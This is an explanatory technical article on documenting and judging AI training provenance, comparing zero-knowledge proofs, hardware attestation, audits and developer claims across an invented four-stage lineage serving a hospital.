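# Recording and judging AI training lineages in which some stages are proved and others only attested, audited or claimed

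## Training lineages and the four kinds of evidence for a stage

A training lineage is the sequence of training stages that leads to a deployed AI model. Each stage starts from a checkpoint (the model's saved weights, or numerical parameters, at one point in training), changes those weights by running a learning algorithm over data, and saves a new checkpoint. Developers who want a model for a particular use seldom train it from scratch. They train an existing checkpoint further, and the earlier stages often ran in another company's data centre.

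The first stage is normally pretraining, in which a model learns its weights from scratch on a very large dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that pretraining takes more resources than any other stage and that only a few organisations typically do it, so everyone else builds on the checkpoints they release. Fine-tuning then adapts a checkpoint to a task with a smaller dataset. It can change all the weights, or it can freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter, which the serving software loads with the frozen base. Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints without any new training. A merged checkpoint inherits from all its sources, so its lineage is a graph, with checkpoints as the nodes and stages as the edges.

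A provenance record lists the stages of a lineage and the evidence for each. It is written for relying parties, the people who use it to make decisions, such as a regulator who needs to know how much computation went into a model, a hospital that wants to know what text it was trained on, or an insurer. They need a record because they cannot tell from the finished weights how the model was trained. With ordinary software, a sceptic can compile the source code again and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the vendor shipped. This check does not work for training, because small differences in how processors schedule and round their arithmetic add up over millions of steps. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A sceptic who repeats the training and gets a different file therefore learns nothing from the mismatch.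 The evidence has to come from other sources, and most of it has to be produced during training.

### A running example

The following invented lineage is the running example. It has four stages, each supported by a different kind of evidence. Compute is given in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed in a stage.

| Stage | Input | Output | Compute (FLOP) | Share of total | Backing |
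|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | random weights | W1 | 10^24 | 98.9% | claimed |
| Continued pretraining on medical text | W1 | W2 | 10^22 | 0.99% | audited |
| Instruction tuning | W2 | W3 | 10^21 | 0.099% | attested |
| Adapter fine-tuning | W3 | W4 (deployed) | 10^19 | 0.001% | proved |

Continued pretraining extends the same training on a narrower body of text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests by showing it examples of requests with good answers. A large laboratory might have run the first stage, and a small medical software company might have run the last.

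The reader needs two terms to understand the final column. A statement is the exact sentence about a stage that the evidence is meant to support, such as "this adapter training started from W3, used this dataset and produced W4". The backing is the kind of evidence behind that sentence. In this lineage, a developer's word backs nearly 99 per cent of the computation, and a cryptographic proof backs about 0.001 per cent. This distribution is ordinary, for reasons given after the definitions.

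### Commitments and signatures

All four backings can make use of two cryptographic tools, neither of which is itself evidence about training.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a checkpoint or dataset without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines it as hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that whoever made it cannot later open it to different contents. One common construction uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. The developer cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece with some random padding so that nobody can test guesses, then hashes the results in pairs repeatedly until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The developer can later open a single piece and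 show that it belongs under the root. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift from editable logs towards lineage records of this sort, in which a single root covers datasets, preprocessing scripts, settings and weights, and changing any of them changes the root.

Relying on a commitment requires trusting the mathematics of the hash function and very little else. But a commitment fixes only what a file contains. Cesarano and Monperrus write that a checkpoint's hash "reveals nothing about the process that produced it". In a lineage, commitments are most useful at the joins, where one stage's output checkpoint must be the next stage's input. If the evidence for instruction tuning and the evidence for adapter fine-tuning contain the same commitment to W3, they concern the same weights.

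A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. The reader has to trust that the signer kept the secret key private and that the public key belongs to the named signer. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how, early in 2026, attackers got into the automated build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. A pipeline hijacked this way can still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate build system did produce the file.

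### Proved, attested, audited, claimed

**A zero-knowledge proof** lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. The verifier must accept an honest proof of a true statement and reject any proof of a false one, though most practical systems guarantee the rejection only against cheaters with realistic computing power. To prove a training step, the developer first rewrites the whole calculation as algebraic constraints over a finite number system, such as the integers modulo a prime. These constraints cover the forward pass that yields the model's error, the backward pass that works out how each weight should change, and the update itself. The developer then proves that it knows values satisfying every constraint. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

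*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this works over a whole stage. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting weights. For each step, it proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the update followed the stated procedure. Each proof binds a hash of the state before the step to a hash of the state after it. The trainer then folds the step proofs into one short proof for the entire run. In the running example, a proof of this design would tie W3 to W4. The verifier has to trust the cryptographic assumptions, the software that turned the training procedure into constraints and, in some schemes, that someone carried out a one-time setup honestly. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer or any chip maker.

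**A hardware attestation** is a report, signed by a chip, of which code ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted execution environments, modules built into a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) uses a simpler device, the Trusted Platform Module found on most server motherboards. As the machine starts up, the system hashes the firmware, the bootloader and critical system files, so any tampering with them changes the recorded values. The module then binds the training procedure and the input data to the resulting weights. The paper's prototype, AICert, covers only fine-tuning. Attestation is faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trusting the hardware vendor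 and the design of the protected environment.

**An audit** is an examination by an independent party that ends in an opinion. The auditor may read training logs and code, sample the data, compare the stated compute with the bills for it, and interview the engineers. A relying party has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, and that the developer showed the auditor everything relevant. Aguirre and Millet raise two difficulties. First, because nobody can reproduce the weights, an auditor who has inspected the code and data still cannot be sure that a particular checkpoint came from them. Second, a developer could let the auditor examine one model and then deploy another. Including a commitment to the checkpoint in the audit report largely solves the second problem, provided someone checks the deployed weights against it, but does not address the first.

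**A claim** is a statement that the reader has to trust the developer about, perhaps in a technical paper or in a model card (a short public description of a model). Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work to tempt developers into under-reporting how much training went into a model, or how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product, though they do not assume bad faith. A signed statement still counts as a claim, because the signature adds no evidence that the statement is true. It does make the statement harder for the developer to disown later, which has some value in court.

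### Why the evidence is uneven

Some stages are left unproved in large part because proofs take so much computation. A proof of training grows with the run, because every step adds another forward pass, backward pass and update to the calculation. Xia and colleagues report that the prover VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to prove a single adapter step on a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA's developers put that at about a thousand times the duration of the step itself. When Xia and colleagues measured VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, they found a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times, rising with the length of the input.

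At two to four minutes a step, proving a run of a thousand adapter steps would occupy one processor for roughly a day and a half to three days, which a company could tolerate. At the same thousandfold factor, proving a three-month pretraining run would take about 250 years on the same machines. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because adapter training keeps the base weights fixed, so one commitment to them serves for every step, whereas pretraining changes all the weights at each step.

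*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Kaizen, an earlier system it cites, needs about 15 minutes per training iteration even for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer instead commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed checkpoint gets on them. The work required no longer depends on how long training took. But the proof covers only the checkpoint's score, not how it was trained, so it would be wrong to record it as proof of a training stage.

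So the stages with proofs are mostly those that take little compute, which are usually the late ones. Attestation would be the obvious substitute for proof in the stages that take more compute, but Cesarano and Monperrus judge that it does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

Ownership is the next reason. Balan and colleagues describe a market in which firms sell, license or release base models for others to adapt. The company that adapts one cannot prove or attest a stage it did not run. It may hold W1 but none of the data used to produce it, which a prover needs. Yet Balan and colleagues observe that, under the European Union's AI Act, a party that does substantial fine-tuning may count as a provider of the system, with a provider's duties.

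A stage's age also limits the evidence available for it. A chip can report only on code that ran while it was measuring, so nobody can later attest a training run that no chip measured. An old run can in principle still be proved, but only if the developer kept the data, the order of the batches and enough of the intermediate states. Few developers have had a reason to, and storage costs money. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, which saves a model's state only at the boundaries between blocks of layers and steps, so that a checker can later recompute what lies between them. Xia and colleagues report that it still stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples of a 14-billion-parameter model and adds 11 to 36 per cent to training costs. For most existing base models, the developer's own run records are the only evidence, and Cesarano and Monperrus say that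 nobody can reconstruct training provenance after the fact.

### The missing end-to-end pipeline

The alternative to a mixed record would be an unbroken chain of proofs. Balan and colleagues describe a framework for this with six steps: checking that the raw data is authentic, turning it into a training set, training the model, evaluating it, running it for users (inference), and removing particular data from it on request (unlearning). The four stages of the running example all fall within the training step. With a complete pipeline, a user who received an answer could verify that a particular model computed it, and that the model came from a specified algorithm and a specified dataset.

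They propose a separate proof for each step. Each step takes in the previous step's outputs and commitments, checks them, does its work, commits to its own outputs, and proves that it did all this correctly. They advise against a single proof of everything because it would need redesigning for each new architecture and would have to prove the training again for every answer. Proof systems that suit training also do not necessarily suit inference.

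As of 2025, no known work had proved the whole chain. Most research proved one step in isolation, without proving how it connected to the others. One major gap was between raw data and the processed data used in training. Another was between proofs of training and proofs of inference, which often use incompatible number formats and proof systems. ZkAudit did link training and inference proofs, so closing the second gap is possible in principle.

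A few searches of preprints up to late 2026, which were not exhaustive, turned up no complete pipeline either, only partial links. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* links committed data to an adapter stage, AFTUNE handles fine-tuning and inference in one system, and *ZKPROV* (2025) binds a model's response to an authorised training dataset. None of them reaches back through pretraining. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) still lists combining software supply-chain guarantees with AI provenance as an open challenge. Commercial products are scarcer than research systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four vendors and found that none offered proofs of inference as a product, though proving inference is a much lighter task than proving training.

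Balan and colleagues also doubt that every use needs the full chain. For some uses, one or two verified steps may be enough, and which ones depends on what the relying party wants to know.

A hospital deciding whether to use W4 will probably notice the proof for the adapter stage first. That proof shows that somebody ran a stated procedure on committed data, but not that the data was accurate or lawfully obtained. It also refers to W3 only through a commitment, so unless the attestation for instruction tuning contains a commitment to the same W3, the proof and the attestation may concern unrelated models. If the hospital only wants to know whether the adapter training used the agreed dataset, the proof may be sufficient. If it wants to know whether the model ever learned from patient records, the answer depends on all four stages. By the weakest-link rule (a conclusion is no better supported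 than the worst-supported stage it depends on), that answer rests on the developer's word about pretraining.

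## Labelling a stage backed by a zero-knowledge proof

The adapter stage from W3 to W4 has the strongest backing in the running example, but the label "proved" is incomplete without a record of what the developer proved. A zero-knowledge proof establishes one exact statement, and systems called proof of training or proof of provenance establish very different ones. Some would not show that the adapter stage took place.

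### The statement behind a full proof of training

A full proof of training supports the following statement: for the committed input weights, data and randomness, the committed output weights are what the stated algorithm produces. For the adapter stage, let D be the fine-tuning dataset, r the random choices (such as the order of the batches) and Π the training program, meaning the loss, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the size of the adapter and the number of steps. The developer publishes Π, or a hash of it, with commitments to W3, D, r and W4. It then proves that it knows contents for all four commitments that satisfy

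W4 = Train(Π, W3, D, r).

Train is a long loop. Each step computes the next training state from the current one and a batch of D determined by r. W4 is the weights in the last state.

The statement has to fix the whole starting state, which includes more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checker must restore to repeat one step of an adapter run: the adapter weights, the two running averages that the optimiser AdamW keeps for every weight, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counter and the place reached in the dataset. If the statement leaves the starting averages free, a developer could begin with doctored values that steer the early updates, and every step would still check out.

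The adapter has two thin matrices for each adapted layer, and the model adds their product to that layer's frozen weights. The commitment to W4 should cover the base and the adapter together. Otherwise a company could serve the proved adapter on a different base.

A developer who picks the random seed can run the stage many times and publish the run whose side effects it prefers. A commitment made afterwards doesn't prevent this. The seed should come from the relying party or a public source, after the developer has committed to D and Π.

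### Proofs of every training step

Early work proved the training of very small models. A 2023 system handled logistic regression, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) covered deep networks and combined the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order in which training ran them.

Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, proves each step of gradient descent with a sumcheck protocol, which verifies a very long sum by checking a polynomial at a few random points. Kaizen then chains the steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each round's proof covers both the current computation and the validity of the previous proof, so the final proof doesn't grow with the number of rounds.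 For VGG-11, which has 10 million parameters, the proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to verify.

VeriLoRA brought the method to language models, but it proves less than its name might suggest to a relying party. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) compares the existing systems and lists VeriLoRA as covering a single adapter step. To label a whole stage with it, a developer would have to prove every step and show that each begins where the last one ended.

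### Fine-tuning bound to a data policy

The proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers the whole stage and also a condition on the data. The trainer hashes every example together with its source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing code. A manifest, fixed before training, sorts the examples into categories and sets a quota for each. The proof shows that the number of examples drawn from each category in an epoch (one pass over the data) stayed within the quota. A hospital could ask for a quota of zero for examples tagged as patient records.

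The verifier can recompute the batches from a shared seed, or the trainer can hide which examples it drew and prove only that they belong to the committed dataset. Hiding them adds about 6 per cent to the proving time.

On a server with up to four 80-gigabyte graphics processors, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small adapter (rank 8) and 31.2 seconds with a larger one (rank 16). The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. The main dataset had 200,000 examples and the batch size was 64, which makes 3,125 steps. Proving them all with the smaller adapter would take about 15 hours, not counting the time to combine the step proofs.

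These figures are self-reported. The paper does not name the base model, its size or the proof library, so readers cannot fairly compare the 16.8 seconds with VeriLoRA's two to four minutes. Its per-epoch timings also assume 10,000 steps, three times what its dataset and batch size imply.

The tolerance matters more to anyone writing a label. Proof systems handle some functions only approximately, so the paper's formula accepts an updated weight if it lies within a margin of the exact value. That margin includes an error allowance of 0.003 for softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. AdamW usually moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which is often near 0.0001 in adapter training. Read literally, the formula would therefore accept a step that left the weights unchanged. According to the paper, proofs failed at once when the experimenters altered the learning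 rate or an optimiser constant, so the implemented check is probably tighter than the formula. The hospital should still ask for the margin on the weights themselves.

### Proofs that leave the training out

*ZKPROV* needs much less computation because it does not prove any training step. An authority, such as a hospital, signs metadata for each approved dataset, including a commitment to its contents. The model provider fine-tunes a base model and commits to the difference between the new weights and the old. For each layer, it derives a vector by hashing secret values tied to the signed metadata, multiplies the difference by that vector, and commits to the result. The provider then proves that the signature is valid, that it did the multiplications correctly, that the committed difference equals one set of weights minus another, and that a hash links the metadata to the user's question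 and the model's answer.

None of this involves running a learning algorithm on the dataset. A provider could obtain a signed dataset, train on different data, commit to the resulting weight difference and pass every check. The paper claims that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data, but the paper's formal definition of soundness covers only whether a cheating provider can get the verifier to accept a proof containing metadata that the authority never signed. The checks also don't show that the model computed the answer, which enters the proof only as an input to the hash. The developers suggest adding Kaizen for the training and a separate system for inference.

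The design was tested on a MacBook Air with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The timings are hard to interpret. One table gives about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds for proving 8 to 32 layers, and another gives exactly the same timings for one to three datasets at 8 layers. A comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds.

| Design | What the proof covers | Model | Prover time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
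| Kaizen | Every step of gradient descent | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | About 15 min per step | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Every adapter step, within a tolerance, plus data quotas | Not named | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | 4.1 MB | 181 ms |
| ZKPROV | A signature on dataset metadata and a difference between weights | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 to 1.5 s, or 122 s | Not reported | 0.4 to 1.5 s |

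For the adapter stage, a ZKPROV label should read "the provider holds a dataset approved by this authority and has committed to a weight difference", not "trained on".

zkLLMPoT also proves only a finished checkpoint's score, not its training. In October 2026 Liang and colleagues reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, with verification taking under half a second. These times cover the main Transformer operations, which they benchmarked separately. Such a proof can usefully accompany a proof of training. For example, an auditor could choose a passage from a patient's file and have the developer prove W4's loss on it. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model memorised the passage. The record should list that result as a statement about W4.

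### The proposal for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that even pretraining could be proved if the auditor checks a sample of the run. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the architecture, dataset and initial weights. During training, the processors hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices on the network hash the traffic between servers. Without the network hashes, a developer could invent an internally consistent run that never happened.

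An auditor freezes these hashes, then picks a step and some random entries in that step's calculations. The developer reruns that part and supplies the values. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, checks the values against the hashes and recalculates the sampled entries. The design also keeps a running total of FLOP inside the proofs, so a developer could commit in advance to staying under a ceiling such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU AI Act.

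Such a proof is more likely to catch a deviation that affects more entries. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing a deviation that affects 1 per cent of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. If the deviation affects one entry in a million, the same sample misses it more than 99.5 per cent of the time. For sampling whole steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 at random has a 5 per cent chance of picking a single altered one. A label for a sampled proof has to state the sampling rate and the smallest deviation the proof would reliably catch.

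Nobody has built this system. Its designers estimate that the preparations would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million parameters or more, which they say nobody has demonstrated. That seems to conflict with their own description of VeriLoRA, so presumably they mean a proof in the floating-point arithmetic that processors use. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each word.

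It could not help with the first stage of the running example in any case, because the hashes have to exist before the auditor asks questions and the developer of W1 finished pretraining without them.

### What a full proof leaves open

A committed file named "de-identified clinical notes" can contain anything, and a licence tag is whatever the person who prepared the data typed in. A hospital's signature helps if the relying party trusts the hospital, but the relying party then depends on the hospital's own checks. Allen and colleagues make the same distinction for programs that fetch data from the web: trusted computing can ensure that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also leaves preprocessing unproved. It records a digest of the preprocessing code, but its proof begins with the processed examples.

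The statement also doesn't cover where W3 came from. The proof would be just as valid if W3 were a stolen model or random numbers, so how much it supports conclusions about W4's whole history depends on the earlier stages.

The proof also covers only the training run from W3 to W4. It would remain valid if the developer had trained fifty other adapters and discarded them, or had trained W4 further and put the result into service. Comparing the served weights with the commitment to W4 detects the later training, but not indirect training, where D consists of answers written by another model that learned from patient records. A proof about one run cannot support the claim "Nobody used patient data", because that claim covers everything the developer did.

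The last gap is between the arithmetic used in the proof and the arithmetic used in training. Most proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, where the order of additions makes no difference. Graphics processors round as they calculate, so the order can affect the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just above 256 are two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. A proof in whole-number arithmetic therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the processors ran. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proved version of the smaller adapter had about 2 per cent higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the ordinarily fine-tuned version.

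Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap unacceptable for training because they want to verify what the hardware did. They split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits and prove that the rounding followed the standard, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. They are probably right if a regulator is counting computation. The hospital can take the simpler step of insisting that the company deploy the exact file the proof covers. If W4 is the output of the whole-number calculation, what the processors did along the way matters little. The problem arises when a company proves one set of weights but serves a near copy.

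### Soundness and what it rests on

Soundness error is the probability that a verifier accepts a false statement. Proof systems keep it small by testing polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d over a field with F elements agree at a random point with probability at most d/F. In *ZKPROV*'s security analysis, the corresponding term is the number of weights divided by the field size, which is below 10^-66 for 8 billion weights and a field of about 2^254 elements.

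That number is one term in the bound. Developers usually express the rest of the guarantee in bits. At 128 bits, the best known attack needs about 2^128 operations. Nobody will forge a proof by luck at that level. A relying party has more reason to worry about the following assumptions.

Some systems need a trusted setup. The commitment scheme that ZKPROV uses depends on public parameters computed from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could open a commitment to a false value. In that design, the authority that signs the datasets also generates the parameters, so the user has to trust it to do both honestly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also tested a STARK, a type of proof that needs no trusted setup, but the proof was larger (5.7 megabytes instead of 4.1).

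The constraints must also express the training program correctly. Xia and colleagues note that for step-by-step proofs, soundness "depends on the complete encoded relation". For example, AdamW divides by the square root of a number v, which takes a lot of computation inside a proof, so a programmer might let the prover supply a number x and check only that x² times v equals 1. Both x and −x pass this check, so without a further constraint that x is positive, a prover could reverse the direction of an update and still produce a valid proof.

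Finally, the relying party has to run the right verifier. A verification key identifies the constraints that a proof satisfies. If the developer supplies the key and the checking software, the hospital may be checking a valid proof about a different program.

### Flaws in deployed proof systems

Such mistakes have happened in working systems, mostly in cryptocurrency, where proofs protect money and people look hard for errors. Specialists who review proof code often find missing constraints. Setups have also gone wrong. In 2019 the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed that their original setup had published values it should have withheld, which an attacker could have used to create counterfeit coins.

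Other flaws come from how provers generate challenges, the random points at which a proof is tested. Most systems derive these from a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far, so that the prover and verifier don't have to exchange messages. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed that several open-source libraries left some values out of the hash, which let a prover choose those values after seeing the challenge. In 2025 RISC Zero, whose virtual machine is the reference implementation for the frontier pretraining proposal, disclosed that some of its releases were missing a constraint, a flaw that a malicious prover could exploit.

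A proof forged by exploiting a flaw in the proof system passes verification, and an old proof usually gives no sign of whether its maker used the flaw. The record must therefore include the exact version of the proof system, so that when somebody discloses a flaw, relying parties can find the stages it affects and ask for new proofs. Making a new proof requires the records of the original run, so a contract should set how long the developer must keep them.

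Training proofs have more complicated constraints than cryptocurrency proofs and have had far less scrutiny. An independent review of the constraints is more useful to the hospital than more security bits.

### The label for the adapter stage

The label below assumes a proof of the verifiable fine-tuning kind. The details are invented, and a real record would also give the hashes.

| Field | Entry for the stage from W3 to W4 |
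|---|---|
| Statement | Starting from the committed W3, with the committed dataset D and a seed that the hospital supplied after the commitments, 2,000 AdamW steps of program Π produce the committed W4. No example tagged as a patient record entered a batch. |
| Coverage | Every step; no sampling. |
| Proof system and version | Name and release of the prover and verifier, the verification key, the date of the check, and the date of the last search for disclosed flaws. |
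| Parameters | 128-bit security target; rank-8 adapters; fixed-point numbers with 14 fractional bits; the largest permitted error in each updated weight. |
| Assumptions | The hash function and proof system are secure; at least one participant in the setup destroyed its secret; the constraints match Π, according to a named reviewer; the hospital obtained the verifier and its key independently of the developer. |
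| Exclusions | Whether the tags on the data are accurate and the data lawful; how W3 came about; any other training runs; changes to the model after W4; the floating-point operations that the processors carried out. |

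## Labelling a stage attested by trusted hardware

In the running example, the instruction-tuning stage from W2 to W3 used a hundred times as much computation as the adapter stage. Proving it would take far longer, so the developer attested it instead. In the closest published experiments, attestation adds only one or two per cent to the training time. But it depends on a chip made by one company, possibly updated by another and kept in someone's server room. The label for W3 has to record those facts, because since October 2025 researchers have disclosed several ways to forge attestations.

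### From the training program to a result

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary. It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, and its signed report is called evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and passes an attestation result to the relying party. To do this, the verifier needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches that the machine measures and signs correctly, and a reference value provider, who supplies the measurements that a good machine should report.

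*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that is the closest published match to the W3 stage. The prototype uses one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) and an Intel processor with TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from its host computer. For W3, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The host starts a virtual machine containing the operating system, the software libraries and the training program. Intel's TDX software hashes this image before it runs.
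2. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, and sets up an encrypted session with the virtual machine.
3. Someone sends a request naming the operation, W2, the dataset, the training settings and a challenge, which is a value that marks the request as new. The program hashes the inputs as it loads them into protected memory, trains the model and hashes W3.
4. The processor binds the challenge and these hashes to the hash of the image. A separate Intel component then signs the whole. The signed document is called a quote.
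5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine Intel machine and that the challenge is correct. It compares the measured software and firmware with the reference values, and the hashes of W2, W3 and the dataset with those in the record.
6. The verifier sends its result to the hospital.

Intel and NVIDIA can supply reference values for their own firmware, but not for the developer's training program. Someone independent of the developer has to read the source code, build the image and publish its hash. If the developer supplies the hash, a match shows only that the developer ran the program it chose.

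Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no trustworthy clock. A challenge shows that the machine signed the report after someone chose the challenge, but not how long after. The hospital should therefore choose the challenge itself, before training starts, and get a copy of the quote as soon as training ends.

RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the developer obtains a result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier it chooses. The background-check model suits training records better, because somebody may have to check the evidence again years later under different rules. A hospital that accepts a result under the passport model should ask for the quote as well.

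### The trust tiers

A result can be more informative than "passed". Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, propose a common format in an IETF draft that is still a work in progress. The verifier gives each aspect of the machine a value in one of four tiers:

- **None:** the verifier makes no assertion, because the evidence was insufficient or unfamiliar, or because the verifier malfunctioned.
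- **Affirming:** the verifier vouches for this aspect.
- **Warning:** the verifier has a reservation about it.
- **Contraindicated:** the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect.

If several values apply, the verifier has to start with the worst tier. A hospital still has to check for "none". A verifier that can interpret Intel's quote but not NVIDIA's report could affirm the processor and assert nothing about the GPU, where nearly all the training happened. A policy that rejects only warnings and contraindications would accept that result.

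The tiers describe the machine. An affirming result for every component would be compatible with a dataset full of patient records.

### What the quote says about W3

For fine-tuning, the prototype's quote supports a statement of this form:

W3 = Opt(W2, K, T, D),

where Opt is the named training method, K is the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), T is the training configuration and D is the dataset. The quote contains a hash of each, plus the GPU's report. This is close to the statement behind a full proof of training, and it also leaves open how many other runs the developer made and threw away. The difference is in the backing. A verifier of the proof checks the calculation, whereas a verifier of the quote checks that a trusted machine reported the calculation.

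Hashing the dataset is harder than it sounds. Training programs usually leave a large dataset on disk and fetch records in random order, and the host could alter a record between the initial hash and its use. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record when the program reads it, together with its index, and multiply the results:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) in a finite field,

where b is a record with its index and M_b is the number of times it occurs. If three records hash to 2, 3 and 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 101, the result is 30 in any order. If the host returns the wrong record for an index, the result changes.

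The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. The formula would give the cube of the one-pass value for three passes, so a label for a longer run should state the number of passes. The resulting value won't match an ordinary hash of the same file. The prototype can issue a separate attestation that the value and the hash came from the same dataset, and the hospital needs this attestation if the agreed dataset has only an ordinary hash.

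The researchers fine-tuned three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 instruction-and-response pairs. Attestation added 0.10 to 2.27 per cent to the running time. Hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds, while fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on it took 311. The same hashing added 60 per cent to preprocessing time, which is otherwise about 4 milliseconds a record. The baseline for all these figures was a machine already running TDX, so they exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

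### Laminator and the comparison with proofs

The prototype builds on Laminator, an earlier system for smaller models. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, wanted to make model cards verifiable. They ran Python scripts inside SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program. Each script measures one property, and the processor signs the result. Their design also includes fairness and robustness, but they timed these four attestations:

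| Attested property | Added time |
|---|---|
| The distribution of an attribute, such as sex or race, in a dataset | 0.36 to 2.05% |
| A model came from a given dataset, architecture and configuration | at most 0.32% |
| A model has a given accuracy on a given test set | at most 0.35% |
| A model gave a particular answer to a particular input | 39 to 3,955% |

The last row is high because producing a signature takes about 30 milliseconds and a small model can answer in less than one. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then using it for every answer. They report that this cuts the overhead to between 0.17 and 1.17 per cent, but these figures appear to be ratios mislabelled as percentages, so the range should be 17 to 117 per cent. For the smallest model, they give 0.88 milliseconds of overhead on a baseline of 0.75, which is 117 per cent. The overhead matters little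 for W3, because a training stage needs only one signature.

Duddu and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs work well when there are many verifiers but take too much computation and apply to too few properties. Their example is a proof for logistic regression, a very simple model, which took 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 records. Laminator can attest anything that a Python script can measure. Duddu and colleagues did not run the two methods side by side, though, and only conjecture that attestation makes verification more efficient.

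Laminator and Kaizen can be roughly compared on VGG-11. Laminator trained the network for ten passes over 11,852 images in 311 minutes, and attestation added 1.18 seconds. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step. If each step used 64 images (the Laminator paper gives no batch size), the run would have about 1,850 steps and take Kaizen about 19 days to prove. The hardware and settings differ, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 1.18 seconds and 19 days.

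Attestation compares less favourably with proof on security. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked attestation keys would compromise the mechanism, but treat preventing leaks as the chip maker's job. That is reasonable for a paper about software, but a relying party choosing between a proof and an attestation can't ignore the risk of a leak.

### Training on many machines

Asokan's slides on both systems, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, list the restriction to one processor and one GPU among the systems' limitations. An H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, one GPU would need about 29 days for the 10^21 FLOP of instruction tuning, which is slow but possible. It would need more than nine months for the medical pretraining and about 80 years for the original pretraining.

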